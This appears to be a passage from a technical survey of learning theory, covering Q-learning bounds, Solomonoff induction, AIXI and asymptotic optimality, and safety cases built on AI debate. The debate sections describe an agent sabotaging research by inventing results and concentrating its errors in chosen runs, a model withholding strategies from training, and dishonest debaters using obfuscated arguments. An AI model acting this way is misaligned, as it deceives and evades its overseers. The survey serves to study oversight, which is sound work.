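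Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of Q-learning remain bounded if the estimates are linear in the weights and the agent explores in a suitable way. In 2025 researchers added a finite-time rate at which the weights approach a bounded region. Boundedness rules out the explosion in the two-state example, but it doesn't show that the agent learns anything, since a rule that leaves all its weights at zero also keeps them bounded. The 2025 work also gives a finite-time result for Q-learning with a table when the agent chooses its actions by a softmax of its own current estimates, whereas most earlier rates assumed a fixed exploration policy.

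### Language models

Developers now use policy gradients to train language models, where the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, so bounds that grow with the number of states are useless. Training a model from random weights would also resemble the combination lock, with 50,000 buttons instead of two. Reinforcement learning is practical here because pre-training has made good answers fairly likely.

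Training can stall when good answers are still unlikely, as in the softmax examples. In GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the update compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, the differences are all zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and writes 16 answers at a time, all 16 are wrong 99.8% of the time.

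Two theoretical results from 2025 make this dependence more precise. Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi studied algorithms that can use a pre-trained model only by sampling from it. They proved that the model's coverage, roughly how likely it already is to produce good answers, sets a minimum running time for any such algorithm.

A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers. Noam Razin and colleagues proved that if the reward model gives nearly the same score to most of the answers the language model currently writes, policy gradient training is slow, even if the reward model ranks all answers perfectly. A less accurate reward model that separates those answers more clearly can therefore produce a better language model within a limited training time.

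These results concern how long training takes, whereas the bounds by Zhu and colleagues in the section on neural networks apply to a finished model. If training stalls because the model never finds a correct answer, its measured accuracy stays low, and so does the accuracy those bounds guarantee.

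## Universal prediction and agents that are optimal in the limit

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that can learn any pattern a computer program could generate. It needs no table of states and no hand-picked class of models. Its expected squared errors over an infinite future add up to a finite number, though that number may be in the billions, and no computer can run the predictor. Agents that act on such predictions have worse guarantees. An agent that provably becomes optimal in every computable world will end up destroyed or incapacitated if the world is dangerous enough.

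### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and gives a probability for the next bit. A hypothesis is a computable rule that gives every finite sequence $x$ a probability $\mu(x)$. It can describe a fair coin, the binary digits of π or a simulated weather station with random gusts. Since there are only countably many programs, there is a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ of all such hypotheses. Give each one a positive weight $w_i$, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and mix them:

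$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

The probability of a 1 after $x$ is then $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, which is Bayesian updating with the weights as the prior. Solomonoff's weight for a hypothesis $\mu$ is roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$ on a universal machine, a reference computer that can run every program.

If $\mu$ is the true source of the data, the mixture gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Charge a predictor $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever it gave probability $p$ to the bit that came up. The mixture's total cost then exceeds that of the true source by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, on every sequence and at every length. For a single bit, predicting $q$ when the true probability is $p$ costs on average at least $2(p-q)^2/\ln 2$ extra bits. Adding this up over all bits gives the squared-error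 form of the bound, which goes back to Solomonoff's work of 1978:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \;\approx\; 0.35\,K(\mu),$$

where $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the two probabilities of a 1 at time $t$.

For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence runs.

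The bound limits how many errors there are but not when they occur. A very short program can print $10^{10}$ zeros and then ones for ever. Just before the switch, the predictor will still assign a high probability to another zero. A user can't calculate the bound either, because it depends on the unknown source. Even for a known source, no algorithm can compute $K$ in general.

The same argument is more useful for a short list of hypotheses. If a forecaster mixes 1,000 weather models with equal prior weights, the mixture's total log loss is at most $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, higher than that of the best model. This bound holds for any weather, and a computer can calculate the mixture.

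### A coin flip for 317 years

The bound also depends on the reference machine. Different universal machines assign different program lengths, but by the invariance theorem the difference between any two machines is at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this constant can be arbitrarily large if one chooses the machine after the sequence.

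It is easy to build a bad predictor that has the guarantee. One example gives a fair coin a weight of $1 - 2^{-N}$ and an ordinary Solomonoff mixture the remaining $2^{-N}$, with $N = 10^{10}$. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a combination of this kind is itself a universal mixture. If the sequence is 010101…, the ordinary mixture soon learns the pattern, and its weight relative to the coin's then roughly doubles with each observation. But the coin's initial weight is about $2^N$ times larger, so the predictor gives both bits a probability of about one half for the first ten billion observations. At one observation a second, that takes 317 years, the same time as for the rule that outputs 42 in the first section. The total squared error reaches about 2.5 billion, which is within the bound of roughly 3.5 billion.

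Good predictors, on the other hand, lack the universal guarantee if they are computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a bit to which it assigns no more probability than to the other. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to each of the predictor's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close an estimate is.

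So the guarantee doesn't cover any predictor that people could actually use, but it does cover one that is useless for three centuries. Solomonoff considered his theory a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal machine. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone has justified a choice of machine.

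### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that a formal theory of induction needs a universal measure of simplicity, and program length looks like a good candidate. One can then argue for the razor as follows: Solomonoff's predictor favours sequences with short programs and provably converges to the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

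Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rejects this argument. The proof of convergence needs the true source to have a positive weight, but it doesn't matter which hypotheses have the large weights. If we swap the weights of a ten-bit program and a million-bit program, the predictor still converges. He uses a theorem that the predictors obtained by feeding random programs to universal machines are exactly those obtained by mixing all effective hypotheses with computable weights. (A hypothesis is effective, roughly, if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below.) Using the predictor therefore means assuming that the source is effective. The convergence theorem shows that the predictor converges if that assumption is true, as any Bayesian mixture does when the source is among its hypotheses.

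The forum post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues the opposite. It assumes that a computer program generated the world and that, since we don't know the program, we should treat its bits as coin tosses. A hypothesis with a code of $\ell$ bits then has a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, so the preference for short codes follows without an extra assumption. This answers the charge that the weights are arbitrary, for someone who accepts the coin tosses. But the post acknowledges that the theory is quite sensitive to the choice of machine, so the argument doesn't settle which hypotheses have short codes.

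Some defenders look for support in neural networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) chose a network's weights at random and found that it produced functions with short descriptions, under a standard compression method, far more often than others. They summarize Sterkenburg's objection, consider the philosophical question open, and see a qualitative similarity between such networks and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that every predictor favours short descriptions in some language. He thinks the finding is interesting as evidence about one particular bias, and that researchers should ask which kinds of data that bias helps with.

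Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that two common defences are incompatible. Proponents respond to worries about the choice of machine by saying that the predictions converge in the limit anyway, and to worries about incomputability by saying that one can use a computable approximation. But no computable approximation has the same limiting behaviour, so proponents who rely on one can no longer appeal to convergence to defend their choice of machine.

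### Logical induction

Solomonoff's predictor also assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't represent a mathematician's uncertainty about a conjecture. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with *Logical Induction*, which describes a computable algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market and require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded amount. In the limit, the probabilities are consistent with each other and provable statements get probability 1. For any efficiently generated list of provable statements, the algorithm also learns to give each new one a high probability, often long before it could find the proof. But no computable rate of convergence can hold for all statements, because a program could use it to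 separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets their criterion, so a market can meet it even if its prices are nonsense for the first $10^{10}$ days.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent. Its hypotheses are environments, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and rewards given any sequence of actions. AIXI mixes all effective environments, as Solomonoff's predictor mixes all effective sequences, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the expected discounted average reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$.

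AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may learn nothing about those it avoids. A bad prior is therefore much more harmful than in pure prediction. Leike and Hutter prove this with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like an ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior gives $\nu$ ten times the weight of $\xi$.

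While the agent does nothing, both components predict the same observations, so the odds stay at ten to one. Any other action has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it leads to zero reward with probability 10/11. If doing nothing has an expected value above 0.1, the agent does nothing and never finds out whether another action would give a reward of 1 forever. Unlike this agent, the coin-flip predictor above kept receiving data that contradicted its prior, so it recovered after ten billion bits.

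Requiring machines to simulate each other with short translators would not exclude the prior in this example. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it is also short because "do nothing" is a short policy. Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but report that the best-known attempt to define a natural machine failed.

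Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. If a rival does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that acts as $\pi$ does, and 0 to any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. The same argument applies to a policy that always presses the same key, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

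Similar problems affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's value over all environments with Solomonoff-style weights. AIXI scores highest if it uses the same machine as the test, but it can score close to the minimum if it uses a different one. The test's machine can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

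### Which agents become optimal

Researchers therefore looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$ and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero only on average over time.

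AIXI has neither property. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal, because such agents explore too little. For deterministic environments, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that weakly optimal agents exist for some kinds of discounting, including the usual geometric kind, but that none of them is computable and that no strongly optimal agent exists for any reasonable discounting. The task is easier for a finite or compact class of environments, where optimism is enough, as Sunehag and Hutter show in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012).

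Thompson sampling is an older and simpler idea in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Since the true environment never loses all its probability, the agent keeps drawing it. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap tends to zero in any countable class of environments.

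Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then presented Inq, an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded. This is consistent with the 2011 result, which concerned agents that choose their actions without randomness. Each time such an agent explores, it can lose a fixed amount of reward. Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This probability tends to zero, and so does the expected loss, although Inq never stops exploring for good.

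### The button

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step for ordinary work and can press a button at any time. In world H, pressing the button brings a reward of 1 at every later step, while in world D it ends all reward. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses it.

| Agent | Reward per step in H | Reward per step in D | Asymptotically optimal in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| never presses | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
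| presses at the first step | 1 | 0 | yes |
| works for $10^{10}$ steps, then presses | 1 in the end | 0 in the end | yes |

In H, a better course is always available to an agent that has not pressed the button, so an agent must eventually press it with probability 1 to be asymptotically optimal there. The agent has the same observations in D until it presses, so it must press in D as well. After that, the best possible value in D and the agent's value are both 0, so the agent is optimal in D.

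This happens because the definition compares the agent with the best continuation from its current position, not with the best it could have done from the start. Leike and Hutter had already warned that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap. Regret is measured from the start, so it would count the ruin as a loss, but no agent can keep its regret low in both worlds. If the agent has probability $p$ of ever pressing, it eventually loses an average of $0.5(1-p)$ per step in H and $0.5p$ in D, so it loses at least 0.25 per step in one of them. To prove that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues therefore need the extra assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

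The requirement holds whatever the agent believes about the button. A Bayesian who considers H a million times less likely than D would not press it and would lose the guarantee. Pressing it once is also not enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. If an agent gives up on a risky manoeuvre after 1,000 attempts without benefit, it isn't optimal in a computable world that matches its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt 1,001.

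If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and with unlimited attempts its destruction is certain. The general theorem is that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that no recognizable opportunity to bring it about keeps returning. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call inaccessibility "incapacitation", because a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly optimal agents.

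The theorem assumes that no agent can get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment, because an agent that found a way to do so could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say that the result also holds without this assumption for Inq, Thompson sampling and the other known asymptotically optimal agents. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he gave up asymptotic optimality by never trying it.

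AIXI looks better by comparison. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or pull a lever that gives 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step. A Bayesian agent tries the lever early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the lever will ever work at about 1%, and it does better to leave the lever alone from then on. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, although it violates asymptotic optimality if the lever starts to work at step 200.

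### Safety in the limit

Some researchers have used limits of this kind to argue that an AI system would be safe. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter describe an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes only its reward within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world can't bring it any reward. The agent explores by letting a human mentor act for it, with a probability that tends to zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Under a further assumption about how much memory different models of the world need, they also prove that the agent's model eventually reflects that events outside the room don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to influence them.

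The guarantee holds only eventually, and that delay matters more here than for a coin. Before its model is right, the agent may believe that outside events affect its reward and act on that belief. The theorem doesn't limit how many episodes this lasts or what happens in them. An agent early in learning may be too incompetent to do much harm, but showing this would take a separate argument.

Cohen himself was dissatisfied with guarantees that hold only in the limit. In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he imagines an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone is better off dead. Because cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, the agent has a positive probability of "observing" that sequence, so nobody can prove that it is safe for its whole lifetime with probability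 1. Cohen is willing to accept this risk, but he asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

One commenter suggested aiming for a PAC bound, which would give a time by which the agent is probably close to optimal. This seems to answer the objection about cosmic rays, since they rule out a probability of exactly 1 but not one of 99.9999%. The commenter doubted that such bounds exist for general environments but expected them for Markov decision processes.

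Traps are a problem even in finite Markov decision processes. The two button worlds are tiny examples, and no agent can be close to the best value from the start in both. The standard PAC bounds for finite Markov decision processes avoid this problem by comparing the agent with the best continuation from its current state, so an agent stuck in a trap also counts as optimal. A useful bound needs either an assumption that there are no traps or information about where they are.

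### Asking a mentor

A mentor can supply that information. Cohen and colleagues (2020) present Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets the mentor choose the action, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. They prove that in any computable environment Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The proof assumes a bounded horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's actual policy.

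The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where about a fifth of the cells contained traps that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor. It also did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and a third asymptotically optimal agent, which all explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps.

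The guarantee still concerns only the limit, and it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has ruined itself, the mentor could do no better from there, so Mentee meets the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the agent is safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but it may still enter a trap while maximizing reward with a wrong model.

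Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a regret bound that counts ruin as a loss. According to a comment on Cohen's post, the bound assumes that the environment is a finite Markov decision process. It also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap or a state that corrupts the rewards or the advice, and always has at least some small probability of taking the best action. The agent acts by itself only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible. The agent has to be more cautious when it gives more weight to the distant future.

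In the red button example, the result depends mostly on these assumptions. In D the advisor must never press, and in H it must press with at least some probability, say 1% per step. The advisor therefore has to behave differently in two worlds that look the same to the agent, so the agent can learn from seeing the advisor not press. If the agent starts with even odds and delegates 688 steps without seeing a press, the probability of H falls below 0.1%, and the agent can proceed with its task. An advisor who knows no more than the agent can't meet both conditions.

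The comment also describes weaker versions. In one, the advisor only has to take "good enough" actions, and the bound compares the agent with the best policy that uses only such actions. An advisor who never touches the button would then meet the requirement, but the agent would miss the reward in H. Another allows the advisor a small probability of disaster, because an AI system may have to deal with threats, such as other AI systems, that its human advisor can't handle alone.

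## Training by debate: a safety case built on asymptotic guarantees

The agents at the end of the previous section relied on a mentor who knew which actions were safe. People can't be that mentor if an AI system's work is too complex for them to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training such systems by debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sketched a safety case based on debate. Its central evidence is a theorem about what happens once training has converged.

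### Zooming in on a disagreement

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which a judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. If each round halves the disputed part, 30 rounds reduce an argument of a billion steps to one.

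A debater with unlimited computing power can foresee where every line of argument leads, so honesty is the winning strategy. The honest strategies then form an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can do better by changing strategy.

AISI's alignment team calls this kind of result an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a process meets a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team prefers this to relying only on tests, because tests of today's models may reveal too little about much more capable ones. It thinks full formal verification is probably too hard. In 2025 it acknowledged that it was far from being able to make a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees.

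### Four claims

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre without outside connections and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The safety case makes four claims:

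| Claim | What theory could establish | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has nearly reached the equilibrium | that feasible equilibrium strategies exist | that training found them |
| The system makes few errors there | that its answers match those of a complete debate | that a complete debate leads to the truth |
| The error rate doesn't drift in deployment | a bound on the losses under continued training | that retraining is frequent and works as planned |
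| The remaining errors are tolerable | how many errors to expect | that a disaster would take more errors than that |

The theorem about debate belongs to the second row and doesn't establish when training will get there. When further training brings little improvement, it may have settled at a poor local optimum instead. A capable model might also withhold good strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably and call it a major gap. As weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium, they mention efficient algorithms for games small enough to write down as a table, but a game between neural networks is too large for that. Softmax policy gradient is a reason for caution here, because it always converges but can take exponentially long.

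The theorem alone doesn't establish even the second claim. A complete debate would explore every argument and counterargument and ask human judges about each endpoint. This is infeasible, so debate training tries to reproduce the results with less work. If people systematically misjudge some kind of claim, the complete debate reaches the wrong answer, and training rewards that answer. A debater might also use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Judges who see only one endpoint would miss this, and the protocol behind the safety case doesn't prevent it.

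### Obfuscated arguments

The honest equilibrium is of little use if finding it takes more computation than any debater has. Beth Barnes found this problem in experiments where people debated each other. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an interview from early 2026, Irving recalls that debaters could win by steering the debate into confusing territory.

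Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large secret primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to point to an interval that contains a factor, then to a smaller interval within that one, and so on. That amounts to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

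An earlier protocol, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the entire argument. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that debaters have to spell out only a small part of the argument.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, a prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then chooses one subclaim to examine further and may bet that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. After the last round, human judgement settles the final bet.

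Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and exactly one is false, but neither player can tell which. Bob can show that the claim is false without finding the flaw. He answers that one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so her average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average.

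In general, Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct these probabilities by running gradient descent on a measure of how well Alice can tell the difference. The convergence rate of gradient descent then bounds how much computation Bob needs.

An honest Alice has a harder time than before. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can still give each of them 90% and call the main claim false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. To offset this, the protocol multiplies the stakes in every round by a stability factor $s$. An argument has stability factor $s$ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $s\varepsilon$. For the ten subclaims, $s$ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example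 in which two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most of the studies find this has a stability factor of 4.

With $d$ levels of subclaims, the theorem has two halves:

$$\text{honest Alice's payoff} \ge \frac{1}{s^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any Alice's payoff} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice is correct})}{s^{d+1}} + \eta .$$

The first holds on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, if Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. The second is an average over questions and holds for a suitable Bob, who needs more computation as $\eta$ shrinks. An Alice who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. Near the equilibrium, Alice is correct with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$ if the remaining distance from the equilibrium, the share of unsuitable questions and $\eta$ are all below about $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$.

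### What the theorem costs

These conditions are demanding even for a short argument. A proof with 1,024 steps can be split in half ten times. Each part is correct only if both its halves are, so $s = 2$ and $s^{d+1} = 2{,}048$. An error rate of at most 0.1% requires $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, so $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ is about one ten-millionth. Training has to bring the debaters within that distance of their best possible average payoff, although a single debate can change the payoff by about 1. At most about one question in ten million may lack a suitable honest argument.

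The bound on Bob's size is of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim and $n$ the length of the question. In this example it comes to about $10^{18}$ times $n$, whereas checking the whole proof takes 1,024 steps. The bound may be far from tight, but it gives no reason to hold a debate here.

Debate looks better when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence and still holds without a few of them, because $s$ is then much smaller than $q$. But if $s = 4$, the savings grow with depth only when each claim has more than 16 subclaims, and $2^{3q}$ then exceeds $10^{15}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant, which is reasonable in complexity theory but hides this number.

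The 2025 preprint's main theorem also contained an error, caused by its definition of stability, so the safety case sketch relied on a protocol whose published proof was wrong. Three researchers who later joined the work found and repaired the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. In the interview a few months earlier, Irving mentioned the flaw and said the problem of obfuscated arguments was still unsolved.

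Barnes raised a different objection when commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She praised the technical work but doubted that it resolved her original examples. A protocol can always avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is safe but limits its use. How many important questions have stable arguments has yet to be settled empirically.

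### A thousand errors

An error rate of 0.1% over a million answers means 1,000 errors. Suppose the answers come from 1,000 research runs with 1,000 actions each, and sabotaging a run takes 20 wrong actions. If errors occur independently at random, each run has one on average, and the chance that a given run has 20 or more is about $10^{-19}$. But a system that chooses where to make its errors can put 20 into each of 50 runs and make none in the other 950. Both systems have the same error rate, so the theorem can't distinguish between them.

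Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error. They want to show that the agent can't make enough of them within one run, and that it can't coordinate across runs because the data centre is reset between them. This requires a limit on errors within each run. The 50 sabotaged runs show that a limit on the average error rate over all runs isn't enough.

The safety case also has a separately trained version of the model debate the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 attempts. But a false paper that exploits a blind spot shared by all the human judges may pass all five. *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from UK AISI, still includes how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining error cases.

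### Why the stakes must be low

Continued training during deployment is supposed to keep the error rate from rising. Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound for the total loss compared with an aligned system:

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, $k$ is the number of decisions before the next retraining, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. A new kind of mistake can recur up to $k$ times before training corrects it. As in the earlier regret bounds, the factor $\sqrt{T}$ makes the average loss from such mistakes shrink over time. The second term covers errors that debate doesn't catch, which make up a share $\varepsilon'$ of decisions. Training can't remove these errors, so the average loss from them never shrinks.

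Suppose a bad decision costs at most £100, the company retrains the system after every ten decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring constants, the first term is $100 \times 10 \times 1{,}000$, which is £1 million, or £1 per decision. With $\varepsilon' = 0.1\%$, the second term adds £100,000.

If a single decision can cost £1 billion, the same formula gives £11 trillion. A system that makes 999,999 perfect decisions and one disastrous one is well within that bound. The bound is useful only when no single decision can do much harm, which is why the safety case needs a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues concede that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope earlier systems could do alignment research under low-stakes conditions, and that some techniques might extend to high-stakes ones.

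### Is it worth studying limits?

One argument for studying limits starts from Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power have tended to work best in AI research. Some safety researchers conclude that safety methods should also improve with computing power, or capabilities will outgrow them. Longer debates might do this, and so might the Scientist AI predictor discussed in the next section. On this view, theorists should determine whether a method is safe in the limit, and experimenters should check whether real training satisfies the theory's assumptions.

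More computing power doesn't help if a training method converges to a bad result. When developers train a language model against a learned reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, but beyond some point the quality of the answers falls. Researchers who know what a method like this converges to can at least discard it before relying on it. Irving adds that theory lets people reason about systems that don't exist yet, as long as they imagine those systems correctly.

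An asymptotic guarantee can also leave out how many examples it takes to find a rare danger. If one question in a million triggers a catastrophic answer, a test of a million random questions has a 37% chance of missing it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a related lower bound for a family of protocols in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. In a worst-case example, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of possible states. He concludes that exploitation of flawed rewards is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that oversight should focus on situations where errors would do the most harm.

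His conclusion is broader than the worst-case example alone can support, and a debate opponent looks for flaws instead of waiting for a random sample to contain one. But the debate theorem also averages over questions, so a system can have an error rate below 0.1% and still give a catastrophic answer to one question in a million.

### What the experiments have tested

Researchers have hardly begun to test the theory in experiments. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, such as the story the questions were about, but not when the judge knew as much as the debaters. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that even with frontier models, researchers have found it hard to show benefits beyond two turns of debate. It also calls for experiments on whether small changes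 to the inputs upset the results, because theorists may be unable to prove stability.

Irving describes a worrying result from one of the better experiments, in which a program verified the debaters' quotations from a story hidden from the judge. Honest debaters still won when the researchers turned the verification off. In theory they should have lost their advantage, since the judge could no longer tell real quotations from fake ones. The models may have been bad at inventing plausible lies, or inclined to tell the truth. Either way, the experiment did not test the equilibrium, and its encouraging result may not hold for models that are better at lying.

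In February 2026, UK AISI announced funding for 60 alignment projects as part of a £27 million programme. Irving has since left to cofound Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

### How developers argue

Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. By Irving's account in early 2026, developers' plans relied mostly on experiments and monitoring. The developers intended to train models to be honest, look for warning signs inside them and limit the damage a misaligned model could do. They hoped this would be enough until AI systems could help find better safety methods.

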